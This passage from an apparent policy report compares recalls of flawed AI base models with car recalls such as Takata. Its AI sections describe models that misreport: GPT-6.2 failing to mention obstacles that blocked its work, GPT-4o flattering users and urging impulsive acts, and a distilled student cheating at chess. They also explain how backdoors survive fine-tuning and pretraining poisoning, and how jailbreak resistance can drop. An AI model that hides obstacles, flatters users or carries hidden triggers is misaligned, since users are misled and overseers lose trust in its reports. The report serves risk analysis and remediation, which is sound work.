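| Law | −28.4 | −35.9 | not tested | not tested |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Programming data barely affected the Qwen model but cut the smaller Llama model's refusal rate from 78% to 14%. So knowing which base model a company used or what kind of data it added isn't enough. *SafeTune* recommends measuring every fine-tuned model separately.

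*SafeGene* (2026) tested five model families on four tasks and found that fine-tuning raised the average success rate of attacks on their safeguards from 32.2% to 39.9%. But the effect can vary widely between products, even within one field. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a Llama model gave unsafe responses to 1.6% of high-risk medical questions. A medical version of it called UltraMedical did so for 61.2%, and another medical version for 4.8%.

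UltraMedical did much better in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), where it was consistently safer than its base model. Three other medical models were less safe than theirs. The two findings about UltraMedical don't necessarily conflict, because it comes in several versions and the tasks were different. But they show why a recall based on one test could wrongly include or exclude a product.

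The choice of test can even reverse the result for a single model. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama model fine-tuned on school mathematics that scored as less harmful than the original on one benchmark and more harmful on another. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned models and found that scores could differ even between models trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds, the numbers that control the chance elements of training.

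Fine-tuning can also improve behaviour that it was not meant to affect. In one of the four settings in *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), training on programming examples made a model's answers more stereotyped, but in another, fine-tuning improved the behaviour the researchers were monitoring.

A provider that asks product makers to check for a flaw should specify the exact test, including the requests to send, the number of attempts and the failure rate that counts as a defect. Otherwise two companies with identical products could reach opposite conclusions.

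### Hidden flaws that survive fine-tuning

An attacker who can tamper with a model's training may plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A backdoor can survive later fine-tuning on clean data. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), researchers planted backdoors in models that use software tools or browse the web, then fine-tuned the models on thousands of clean examples. The backdoors still worked in more than 90% of attempts with tools and in every attempt on the web. But they were unusually strong because the researchers had put them into half of the original training examples for tools and a quarter of those for the web.

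*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) used a much smaller amount of harmful material, 0.1% of the data in a model's initial training. The backdoor survived three later stages of training and worked better in larger models. At four billion parameters, models with a backdoor averaged 58.5% on ordinary benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. A product maker that compared these scores would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

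Fine-tuning on an unrelated task can weaken a backdoor without removing it. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a model revealed its private instructions when the length of the input triggered the backdoor. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles, the trigger still worked about 40% of the time. A product maker that tried the trigger once would have about a 60% chance of missing the backdoor. With ten independent attempts, the chance would fall to about 0.6%.

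Accidental weaknesses can be inherited too. In *One Leak Away*, Tan and Wen (2025) developed attacks on the safeguards of published base models and found that the attacks transferred best to models fine-tuned from the same base. A provider testing for such a weakness therefore has reason to start with the base model's known descendants, even though fine-tuning may have changed every parameter.

### What passes through distillation

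In distillation, the original model is the "teacher" and the new one is the "student". If the teacher often gives the wrong dose for a drug, the student is likely to learn the wrong dose. A developer who knows about such a flaw can look for the bad answers and delete them from the training data. But a student can also acquire a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

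*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiments, in which Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, provided it had the same base model as the teacher. For example, the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

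Dubiński and colleagues tested more worrying traits. They trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, as a harmless stand-in for a backdoor. The teachers did so for 95.5% of such prompts. Students trained only on the teachers' number sequences did so for 23.5%, and they never answered other prompts in French. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess, for instance by overwriting the board position. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

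For these results, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word or number, which contain more information than text alone. When the researchers used only text for the French backdoor, they needed 50 times as many examples and the effect was weaker. They also tested whether skill at counting letters would pass from a Qwen model to a model with a different base, Nemotron, and found no improvement.

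However, a shared base model is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave small teacher models a preference for an animal and trained student models on numbers the teachers generated. They counted how often a student's preference became stronger than that of every comparison model, which had been trained on neutral numbers.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison model | Median increase in those runs |
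|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The advantage of a shared base model disappeared when Tang and colleagues used another kind of distillation, in which the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next word. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. In 13 of the 30, the student learned more from the unrelated teacher than from one with the same base model.

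This is partly because the teacher's probabilities can favour the animal's name even where the text never mentions it. When the researchers left animal names out of the calculation, the effect fell sharply. A company can use this method if it distils its own models or open-weight models, but not if it sees only a hosted model's text.

Other experiments suggest that subliminal learning is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it when they used LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters alone, but not when they trained all the parameters. Tang and colleagues, however, did find it in a small model with all its parameters trained. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same standing instruction as in training, but in only 13% when it had none. *Subliminal Learning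 Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for cats, dogs and tigers and found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

Nobody has established how much subliminal learning occurs in commercial distillation, which uses larger and more varied datasets than these experiments. For now, a provider tracing a flaw has reason to start with students that share the teacher's base model, but it shouldn't assume that all the others are unaffected. It should also test for traits related to the original flaw, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can acquire them too.

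### Records of which model a product uses

A provider that finds a flaw has to work out who uses the model. It knows the direct customers of a hosted model but not necessarily the companies that buy those customers' products. If the model's weights are open, it may not know who has a copy.

Searching by hand is slow. In *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues (2024) read papers and documentation to find medical models that depend on PLIP, which analyses medical images. PLIP's developers had used part of the LAION-5B dataset, in which the Stanford Internet Observatory found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in December 2023. Wang and colleagues spent at least two hours on each model and more than 60 hours in all, and identified four that used PLIP.

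That search showed that the four models were connected to the dataset, but not that they were defective. PLIP's developers had used only 32,000 images from LAION-5B, which may have included none of the illegal ones. The four models were like cars with a part from a suspect factory when no one yet knows whether the part came from a bad batch.

Popular base models have far more descendants. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 tagged derivatives of just four small models on Hugging Face. Checking them by hand at two hours each would take one person more than two and a half years of full-time work. This would still miss untagged derivatives, and the count doesn't show how many of those exist.

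Wang and colleagues propose a "unified model record", a file in a standard, machine-readable format. It would list the models and datasets used to build a model, with their versions. A developer could copy most of the entries from the base model's record. If someone found a flaw in a model, a program could search the records and warn the owners of every model that depends on it. Programmers already use similar tools to check whether their software contains a component with a known security flaw.

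Getting complete and accurate records is harder than designing a format for them. Wang and colleagues had published just over 50 records, while Hugging Face had hosted more than 150,000 models a year earlier. Developers would have to keep the records accurate without any legal duty to do so, and a company that wanted to hide its use of another company's model could leave it out. The proposal allows private records, which would let companies track their own models without publishing the details. A regulator could require companies to share these records with it in confidence.

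A record also has to identify the exact version of the model. A provider can update a hosted model without changing its name, and Hopkins and colleagues warn that an update may break products or make them behave unexpectedly. If the provider doesn't announce the change, product makers face the same problem as the investigators of GM's ignition switch, which kept its part number after a redesign. A permanent identifier for each version would prevent this problem, as long as products also logged which version answered each request.

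For open weights, a developer can calculate a checksum, a short code that almost certainly changes if any parameter does. Two products with the same checksum have the same model, even if their makers call it by different names. But a checksum cannot link a fine-tuned model to its base, because even slight fine-tuning produces a new code. So the product maker has to record where the model came from and any other models whose outputs were used to train it.

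### Reporting a flaw up and down the chain

Records help a provider find affected products, but someone first has to trace the problem to the base model. A user will normally complain to the product maker, which may not know whether the cause is the base model, its own fine-tuning or a document the product retrieved. As Neumann and Singh note, each company usually sees only the parts it manages.

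Passing explanations from one company to the next is an unreliable way to fill these gaps. Hopkins and colleagues simulated chains of models in which each company explained its own model's decisions and combined that explanation with those it had received. The combined explanation became less accurate as the chain grew longer, and in their mathematical analysis the error could grow exponentially with the chain's length. In the simulations, a person who used the combined explanation to get a different decision would have had to change more than necessary.

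The product maker can often learn more by sending the same request to the base model without its own additions. If the fault persists, the maker has good reason to report it to the provider. If the fault disappears, the cause may be one of the additions or the way they interact with the base model. The report should state the model version, the exact input and, because the same request can produce different answers, how many attempts failed.

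When an outside researcher finds an attack that works on one base model, it may also work on unrelated models, so reporting it to one provider would leave the others' users exposed. Publishing the attack would alert every provider, but it would also alert attackers before anyone had fixed the flaw. A central body could receive the report in confidence, test the attack on the main base models and notify each provider whose model is vulnerable. Those providers would then have to warn the companies that build products on their models.

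This is more than NHTSA has to do for a typical part, because the supplier's list of buyers covers most of the companies that need to know. In AI, a list of one provider's customers would omit everyone who uses another model with the same weakness.

### An example with 1,000 products

Suppose a provider finds that certain requests make its base model reveal private data, and 1,000 products are on record as derived from that model. The table groups these products by how they use the model. A product counts as flawed if such a request gets private data from the finished product, including any filters. All the numbers are illustrative assumptions, not estimates from the experiments.

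| How the product uses the base model | Products | Assumed share with the flaw | Expected number with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the hosted model | 500 | 90% | 450 |
| Runs an unmodified copy | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Runs a fine-tuned version | 300 | 50% | 150 |
| Runs a model distilled from it | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 70% | 700 |

A recall based on lineage alone would cover all 1,000 products, including 300 without the flaw. The provider could instead treat the 600 products with an unmodified model as flawed and test only the 400 fine-tuned or distilled ones. It would expect to find the flaw in 160 of these, so the recall would cover 760 products, including 60 without the flaw. Testing the 600 as well would spare those 60, but it might delay the correction for the 540 that need it.

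The provider would have to test all 300 fine-tuned products even if the share with the flaw were 10% or 90% instead of 50%, which would change the expected number of flawed products from 150 to 30 or 270. Testing a small sample would show roughly how many products had the flaw, but not which of the untested ones did. *SafeTune*'s results suggest that knowing the base model and the type of training data would not be enough to predict this.

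Testing products for the flaw would take little work. If the flaw appears in at least 5% of attempts, 60 attempts give about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testing 400 products would take 24,000 requests, which a program can send automatically. Not seeing the flaw would be less reassuring if it were a backdoor, because 60 attempts would miss it if none included the right trigger.

Lineage records would also miss some flawed products. Suppose the developers of another 80 products don't declare that they use the base model, and half of those products have the flaw. The recall would then miss 40 flawed products, however carefully the provider tested the 1,000 on its list. Records may also omit less direct connections. Hopkins and colleagues describe how articles written by one model can end up in the training data of another, whose developer may not know where they came from. A model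 from an unrelated provider may also have the same flaw without any connection to the base model.

The provider could find some of these products by letting any company submit a product for testing, even if the product isn't in the records. If the provider ran the test itself and returned only the result, it would not have to publish the requests that expose private data. This would miss abandoned products that people still use and products whose makers ignore the warning, but it would let a maker with incomplete records find out whether its product has the flaw.

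## Getting recalled cars repaired

A recall makes a car safer only if the owner has it repaired, and federal law does not require owners to do so. After a carmaker identifies every car with a defective part, it still has to find the owners, supply enough replacement parts, and persuade the owners to bring their cars in. All three were difficult in the Takata airbag recalls, the largest in US history.

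### Letters, free repairs and quarterly reports

A carmaker must send every registered owner a first-class letter within 60 days of reporting a defect to NHTSA, according to the agency's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026). The deadline applies even if no repair is available yet, so owners may get one letter about the danger and another when parts arrive. Honda, for example, filed its latest Takata recall on 19 November 2026, after using sales and registration records to find cars in warmer climates, according to Daily Voice's *810K+ Hondas, Acuras Recalled Over Takata Air Bag Issues* (2026). It plans to mail the first letters on 18 December and more once the final remedy is ready, according to ABC News.

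Dealers repair recalled cars free of charge. They may not sell a new car with an open recall, meaning one where the repair has not been done. Used cars are exempt unless they belong to a rental company, so a buyer can unknowingly take over a defect that the previous owner ignored.

The carmaker also tells NHTSA every quarter how many vehicles it has repaired. During the Takata recalls, the rules required these reports for only 18 months, although owners of older cars often respond later. If the share of vehicles repaired is low, NHTSA can press the carmaker to do more or order it to send further letters.

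### Repairs sent over the air

If the fault is in software, the owner may not need to visit a dealer. In an over-the-air repair, such as Tesla's in 2023, the carmaker sends a corrected program to the car through a mobile or Wi-Fi connection. Because the program goes to the car, the repair can work even if the carmaker has only a previous owner's address. The carmaker must still mail the recall letters.

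Not every car can receive an over-the-air update, as Chrysler's camera recall showed, and new software cannot repair hardware that has already failed, such as a damaged charging unit. NHTSA's study gives no separate completion rate for over-the-air repairs, so it is hard to tell how much they improve on dealer repairs.

Carmakers can also use the same connection to warn drivers about faults that a dealer must repair. Some now show recall notices on the dashboard screen when the car starts. In a typical system, the notice returns every seven days unless the driver dismisses it, and the notices start again if the car is still unrepaired after 90 days.

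### Why older cars go unrepaired

NHTSA found an average completion rate of 65.8% for vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022. The average gives more weight to larger recalls and measures completion after at least five quarters of reports. The rate is generally about 87% for vehicles up to three years old. Hyundai's second charging-unit recall, which covered recent models, reached 91%.

Newer recalled cars are more likely to be repaired because their owners still go to the carmaker's dealers for servicing and warranty repairs. The dealer has the owner's telephone number and a reason to stay in touch, since the owner may buy another car. As cars age, owners switch to independent garages, and the cars change hands. In older recalls, the owner or address changes each year for up to 30% of the unrepaired vehicles. At that rate, only about half of a carmaker's records would be correct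 after two years (0.7² = 0.49). One carmaker found that about 45% of owners with open recalls might not be receiving its letters.

Owners who do get the letter may misunderstand or distrust it. In interviews about the Takata recalls, many thought the airbag might fail to inflate, not that it could explode. Some took the letter for a scam or a sales pitch. Repairs are free, but getting one can still cost someone a day's wages. In a 2018 survey, 40% of owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for not getting a repair.

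Some of the unrepaired third are no longer on the road. In the Takata recalls, carmakers classed up to 30% of vehicles as unreachable, for example because they had been scrapped or exported. But one organisation that NHTSA consulted found that as many as half of these labels might be wrong.

### The risk left after a recall

The number of defective cars left after a recall can be estimated as N × q × (1 − C), where N is the number of cars recalled, q is the share with the defect and C is the completion rate. For a million cars with a 1% defect rate and a 65% completion rate, that is 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.35 = 3,500. If every car had the defect, 350,000 would remain.

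The formula assumes that owners of defective cars are as likely to respond as everyone else. When a part deteriorates, the oldest cars are the most dangerous and the least likely to be brought in for repair. The table splits the same million cars by age, using invented figures that give the same overall averages.

| | Newer cars | Older cars | All cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall population | 700,000 | 300,000 | 1,000,000 |
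| Share with the defect | 0.4% | 2.4% | 1% |
| Completion rate | 80% | 30% | 65% |
| Defective cars left | 560 | 5,040 | 5,600 |

The true number of defective cars left is 60% higher than the simple estimate, and nine in ten of them are older cars. Repairing another 30,000 cars would fix 720 defective ones if all 30,000 were older, but only 120 if all were newer.

NHTSA usually cannot make this calculation. When a recalled part is in several makes, models and model years, each carmaker reports only one combined completion rate for all its affected vehicles. NHTSA says this makes it very difficult to see which groups of vehicles have lower completion rates. In the example, the carmaker would report 65%, about the national average, and its report would not show that 70% of the older cars were still unrepaired. The problem is worst for shared parts because their recalls cover the widest range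 of vehicles.

### Too few inflators and a queue by risk

The first obstacle in the Takata recalls was a shortage of parts. By November 2014 owners had taken in only 6% of about 8 million recalled cars, according to Insurance Journal's *8 Million Cars Recalled for Air Bags; Only 6% Repaired* (2014). Honda was meeting Takata every day to discuss supply, and since the start of October it had provided or paid for more than 3,000 loan and rental cars. Honda and Toyota were also looking for other sources of inflators. Takata warned that a wider recall could lead to more deaths by worsening the shortage, which was a real risk even though the company had an obvious interest in a smaller recall.

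NHTSA responded by deciding which cars should be repaired first. A law from 2000 lets it order carmakers to speed up a recall if delay creates a risk of death or serious injury, the recall is unlikely to finish within a reasonable time, and more parts or repair shops could reasonably speed it up. On 3 November 2015 NHTSA used this power to put the carmakers' separate recalls under one programme, which eventually included 19 companies.

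Besides age and climate, a car's place in the queue depended on where its recalled inflators were and how many it had, according to NHTSA's *Fact Sheet* (2015). A rupture on the driver's side was more likely to kill, and cars with two recalled inflators had a higher risk. The original order had four priority groups.

| Group | Vehicles, in general | Parts due by | Repairs due by |
|---|---|---|---|
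| 1 | Model year 2008 or older, from the humid region, with a recalled driver-side inflator | March 2016 | December 2017 |
| 2 | Others with a recalled driver-side inflator, and some from the humid region with the more dangerous passenger-side types | September 2016 | December 2017 |
| 3 | Remaining vehicles with only a recalled passenger-side inflator | December 2016 | December 2017 |
| 4 | Vehicles that would first get a temporary replacement | No separate date | December 2019 |

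As the recalls grew, NHTSA expanded the list to 12 groups and divided the country into three climate zones. The hottest and most humid zone included Florida, Texas, California and Puerto Rico, and the coolest included New York and Minnesota. Carmakers had to start repairs for the last group by September 2020.

### Repairs that had to be repeated

The vehicles in group 4 received new inflators that might have the same defect, because no alternative was available. The propellant takes years to deteriorate, so for some time a new inflator is much less likely to rupture than an old one of the same kind. For cars in humid states with old inflators, this replacement was far better than waiting for an alternative.

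But every owner who received one of these temporary inflators would have to come back. Carmakers were due to recall the last of them in January 2020, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2020). If 80% of owners respond to each recall independently, only 64% get both repairs, and 16% are left with a temporary inflator that grows more dangerous every year. The real share is probably lower than 16%, since people who come in once are likely to come in again.

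### A monitor and a campaign to find owners

The programme had an independent monitor, the lawyer John Buretta. His team tracked the carmakers' progress, ran trials and brought the companies together to compare methods. In *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls*, Buretta (2020) describes how little most carmakers had done at the start. They relied on registration records they seldom updated and sent infrequent letters, usually only in English, that described the defect in technical language.

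Twelve carmakers missed NHTSA's December 2017 deadline for repairing the first three groups of vehicles, according to FenderBender's *NHTSA Wants to Meet with Automakers about Missing Takata Recall Deadline* (2018). They had repaired 65% of the 20 million vehicles in the highest-priority groups.

Repairs then sped up. Carmakers replaced more than 7.2 million inflators in the year to October 2018, or 28% of all replacements up to then, according to Buretta's *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (2018). The table below combines figures from Claims Journal's *Unrepaired Takata Airbags Remain in Two-Thirds of U.S. Vehicles* (2017), Axios (2020) and NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021).

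| Date | US inflators recalled | Still to replace | Replaced or accounted for | Known US deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 43 million | 25 million | 42% | 13 |
| January 2020 | 56 million | 15.9 million | 72% | 16 |
| January 2021 | 67 million | 17 million | 75% | 18 |

Carmakers made nearly 5 million repairs in 2020, but the number still to replace rose that year because the recall grew faster. About 6 million of the 17 million were in General Motors vehicles that NHTSA had added only in November 2020. In the first ten priority groups, the completion rate was 79%.

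After 18 months, the Takata recalls had completion rates 120% to 200% higher than other recalls of vehicles of similar age, according to Buretta. Better outreach was probably not the only reason, since the Takata deaths were national news and NHTSA's order required things of these carmakers that ordinary recalls do not.

### What brought owners in

The most basic improvement was finding each car's current owner. Registration records were enough to reach a completion rate of 50% to 60%, but about half of the records for the remaining cars were wrong. When the monitor's team went door to door in Houston and South Florida, it found that in 80% of these cases the car had been sold and in 20% the owner had moved. When registration records failed, records from garages, insurers and utility companies helped the team identify the correct owner up to 45% of the time.

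By 2018, carmakers that regularly combined and updated data from several sources had completion rates in the first three groups 23 percentage points higher than carmakers that did so less. This comparison may exaggerate how much the data helped, because a company that worked hard on its records probably worked harder on the rest of the recall too.

Visiting owners at home was expensive but effective. In the first trial, in Houston in late 2016, 85% of the owners canvassers spoke to made an appointment. One carmaker asked the owners it visited why they had waited: 29% said they had not understood the urgency, 29% that their car did not run, 28% that they did not deal with dealers, and 14% that they could not do without the car.

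Some carmakers sent a technician to the owner's home or workplace. When canvassers could offer this service, it accounted for 75% of the repairs that followed. One carmaker ran two canvassing trials, and the completion rate was 11 percentage points higher in the one that offered home repairs. Advertising home repairs also increased repairs at dealers, perhaps because owners concluded that a company willing to send a technician must consider the danger serious.

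Owners also responded better to messages from organisations other than the carmaker. Eighteen states sent letters with the logo of their Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which registers cars, to more than 6.5 million owners. Repairs rose by an average of 219% afterwards, according to NHTSA. One carmaker sent three letters using an insurer's records. Each led 13% to 20% of recipients to get the repair, compared with less than 2% for letters it sent using registration records. Part of that gap may be because insured cars are more likely to be in use.

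Postcards from local dealers had a response rate 540% higher than one carmaker's standard postcards, but Buretta's chart puts even the higher rate at no more than 3%. The rise in repairs after a government letter typically lasted only about four weeks. Carmakers therefore had to keep contacting owners, and Buretta credits the combination of methods rather than any single one.

Independent garages were a promising but underused way to get recalled cars repaired, since owners regularly take about 90% of vehicles to one. Several carmakers connected their recall lists to the garages' software, so a mechanic who entered a car's identification number would see an alert. When the carmaker also paid the garage for referring the car to a dealer, nearly 50% of the cars got the repair, two to three times the rate without payment.

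Most of this evidence comes from trials without random assignment, and the monitor was partly judging his own programme. NHTSA acknowledges that there is little scholarly research on what makes owners respond to recalls. It also notes in its study that many carmakers have not adopted the extra sources of owner data, which are expensive and can be unreliable, and that most do not regularly track new owners outside the Takata recalls.

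### The cars that remain

Some owners do not respond to a recall even after many attempts to reach them. Honda recalled one 2002 Accord in 2011 and tried more than 300 times to reach its owner, who never had it repaired. The airbag inflator ruptured in a fatal crash in Kentucky, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Confirms Another Honda Death from Faulty Air Bag* (2022). The owner had bought the car in 2008, so a change of ownership after the recall does not explain why the car was not repaired.

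NHTSA's total of 17 million inflators dates from January 2021. CARFAX, a company that sells vehicle histories, has published more recent counts, but of vehicles, some of which have two defective inflators. It counted 6.4 million unrepaired vehicles in May 2024 (CollisionWeek, *CARFAX Reports 6.4 Million Vehicles Need Takata Airbags Replaced*, 2024) and 5.7 million in April 2025 (Carrier Management, 2025). More than 5 million remained in February 2026 (Carrier Management, 2026). Part of the decline came from owners scrapping old cars, DealershipGuy notes, so it overstates the number of repairs. Honda and Toyota's recalls in November 2026 added about 1.1 million US vehicles.

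The remaining vehicles are unevenly spread among carmakers. Honda, Takata's largest customer, said in 2024 that it had replaced or accounted for more than 95% of its recalled inflators (Claims Journal, 2024). But its Takata recalls covered about 22.6 million inflators, so as many as 1.1 million could have remained. NHTSA's *Consumer Alert* reported that in February 2026 the US arm of Fiat Chrysler told owners of its last 225,000 unrepaired vehicles not to drive them. By then the company had replaced more than 6.6 million inflators.

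NHTSA's count of US deaths rose from 18 in January 2021 to 28 in February 2026, and was still 28 on 1 December. Some of the ten added deaths happened before January 2021, such as one from a 2018 crash in Alabama that the agency confirmed in 2024. But unrepaired inflators become more dangerous with age, so the risk does not fall as fast as the number of them.

### Making repairs compulsory

Some countries require owners to get recalled cars repaired. Germany can withdraw a car's registration if the owner ignores a recall. Australia and Japan temporarily refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata airbags, and Australia reached a completion rate of 99.9%, according to NHTSA. That rate probably includes scrapped cars, but it is still far above any rate that letters and home visits achieved in the United States.

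On 1 December 2026, Eric Green, the trustee of a compensation fund for people injured by Takata airbags, proposed a similar rule to officials in 56 US states and territories. Owners would have to complete Takata repairs before renewing a registration, passing a periodic safety inspection or transferring ownership. EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* (2026) did not name any state or territory that had adopted the proposal.

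The main objection to a registration rule is NHTSA's warning that it would fall hardest on people with old cars, who tend to be poorer and may have no other way to get to work. A milder option is to remind owners of open recalls when they renew their registration. With NHTSA grants, Maryland, California, Texas and Ohio sent notices covering 9.5 million open recalls. Owners had nearly 2 million of the repairs done, or about 21%, while the programmes ran, though some would have had them done without a notice.

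A ban is also unfair if the owner cannot get the part. Germany requires carmakers to confirm that parts are available before they begin a recall. In the United States in 2014, a similar ban would have taken millions of cars off the road while their owners waited for inflators that Takata could not yet supply.

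## Correcting or withdrawing a base model

Many recalled cars stay unrepaired because each owner has to take the car to a dealer. The provider of a hosted model can change it for every customer at once, but this makes a bad correction more harmful because it also changes products that worked well. The provider can't change copies that other companies run themselves.

The table lists six remedies, roughly from the narrowest to the most far-reaching. The speeds for rollback and withdrawal come from real cases, and the others are rough estimates.

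| Remedy | Who can apply it | Speed | Products it reaches | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard in one product | Product maker | Hours to days | One | Legitimate uses of that product |
| Provider-side filter or instruction | Provider | Hours to days | Hosted products it covers | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
| Further training | Provider, or a product maker that can fine-tune | Days to weeks | Products that adopt the new version | Other behaviour, and instructions written for the old version |
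| Rollback | Provider, or a product maker that can choose versions | About a day | Hosted products on the newer version | Improvements since the older version |
| Withdrawal | Provider, sometimes under a government order | Hours | All hosted products | Any product without a substitute model |
| Retraining from scratch | Provider | Months | Products that adopt the new model | Potentially anything, including earlier fine-tuning |

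### A safeguard in one product

A product maker can act without waiting for the provider. It can block certain requests, switch off a feature or require a person to approve the model's actions.

Suppose the model in a coding tool often fails to mention that a file it needed was missing. The tool's software tries to open the file for the model, so it has a record of the failure. The software can add that record to the final report even if the model leaves it out against instructions. This takes only a little ordinary code.

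A safeguard added to one product protects only that product. In the earlier example of 1,000 products, the makers of the 500 that call the hosted model would each have to learn of the flaw, write a safeguard and test it. A small company may never hear of the flaw.

### Filters that the provider runs

A provider can check the requests sent to a hosted model and the answers it returns without changing the model's parameters or requiring product makers to do anything. OpenAI took a step in this direction with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In its safety overview, OpenAI said it had added monitoring for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that conflict with what the model's developers intended. The monitoring covers all outside use in which the model operates software tools, and it takes significant computing power.

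Monitoring only detects a problem. A filter can block requests that trigger the flaw, but it will also block some harmless ones. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day and one in 10,000, or 1,000 a day, triggers a flaw. A filter that catches 95% of these stops 950. If it also wrongly blocks 0.5% of the other requests, it stops about 50,000 harmless ones, or 53 for every dangerous request it blocks. Cutting that 0.5% to 0.05% would still leave about five harmless requests blocked for every dangerous one.

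Some products would suffer much more than others. For example, a company that tests its clients' computers for weaknesses sends many requests that look like preparations for an attack. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced its GPT-6.2 models in November 2026 with stricter safeguards against cyberattacks, and acknowledged that these safeguards might constrain some security testing and research into software flaws.

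### Unreported obstacles in GPT-6.2

A provider can also correct a model's behaviour by giving it an instruction, but the correction may apply only in the provider's own product. OpenAI's new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A user could therefore mistake unfinished work for finished work. OpenAI's safety report on the models, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers the problem in a section headed "Blocker Deception".

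OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduced the omissions. But those instructions are part of Codex, not the models. A company that builds its own coding tool on GPT-6.2 through the API writes its own instructions, so its tool would still have the flaw. In the car analogy, OpenAI is both the parts supplier and one of the carmakers, and it has repaired its own cars. By publishing the test results, it at least gave other companies a reason to check their own products.

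Those companies can't retrain the model, because GPT-6.2 did not support fine-tuning at launch, according to the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark) in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). They can write an instruction like the one in Codex, but it may not work as well in a product that encounters different obstacles, such as a customer-service product whose database does not respond. The Apple researchers who tried to suppress bias with instructions found none that worked consistently across models and tasks. A product maker therefore has to create obstacles deliberately and count how often its own product reports them.

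A product maker could also keep using GPT-6 Astra for as long as OpenAI offers it, but would miss other improvements in the newer models, which took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

### Further training

A provider can correct the model itself through further training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company does this for ChatGPT. After a model's initial training, OpenAI trains it on good answers written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model answers many requests and reward signals score the answers. The signals may measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, or whether users like it. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

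To correct a flaw, the provider can add training examples of better behaviour or a training signal that penalises the flaw. But the signals compete, so a new one can weaken the effect of existing ones. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering answer 6, while a signal based on users' reactions gives the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. These scores and the weights below are invented.

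| Weight of main signal | Weight of user reactions | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 60% | 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Training with the second set of weights favours flattery, even though the main signal still favours honesty. A correction can therefore cause a new flaw in behaviour that nobody meant to change.

Even an improvement to a base model can disrupt products built around its old behaviour. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* that the model writes more concisely by default than its predecessor, so OpenAI advised developers to reconsider instructions such as "be concise". A product that keeps the old instruction may give answers that are too short. Southern also reports a change in how the API handles edited conversation histories, which could affect a product even if the model's answers stayed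 the same.

New versions can also lose protections that older ones had. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites the system card's finding that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, requests designed to get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse, but Mowshowitz thinks this only partly solved the problem. A provider that corrects one flaw therefore has to test again for the old ones.

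### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the chatbot much more sycophantic. The update was meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem for people who had mental-health difficulties or relied on the chatbot emotionally.

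OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The rollback ended about five days after the release began.

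No car recall comes close to that speed. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to do anything to get the older version back. By contrast, Hyundai's second charging-unit recall took more than a year to reach 91% of the cars. But the flawed version had also reached users within two days, whereas a carmaker takes months or years to build a million cars with a bad part. A rollback also couldn't undo anything people had already done on the chatbot's advice.

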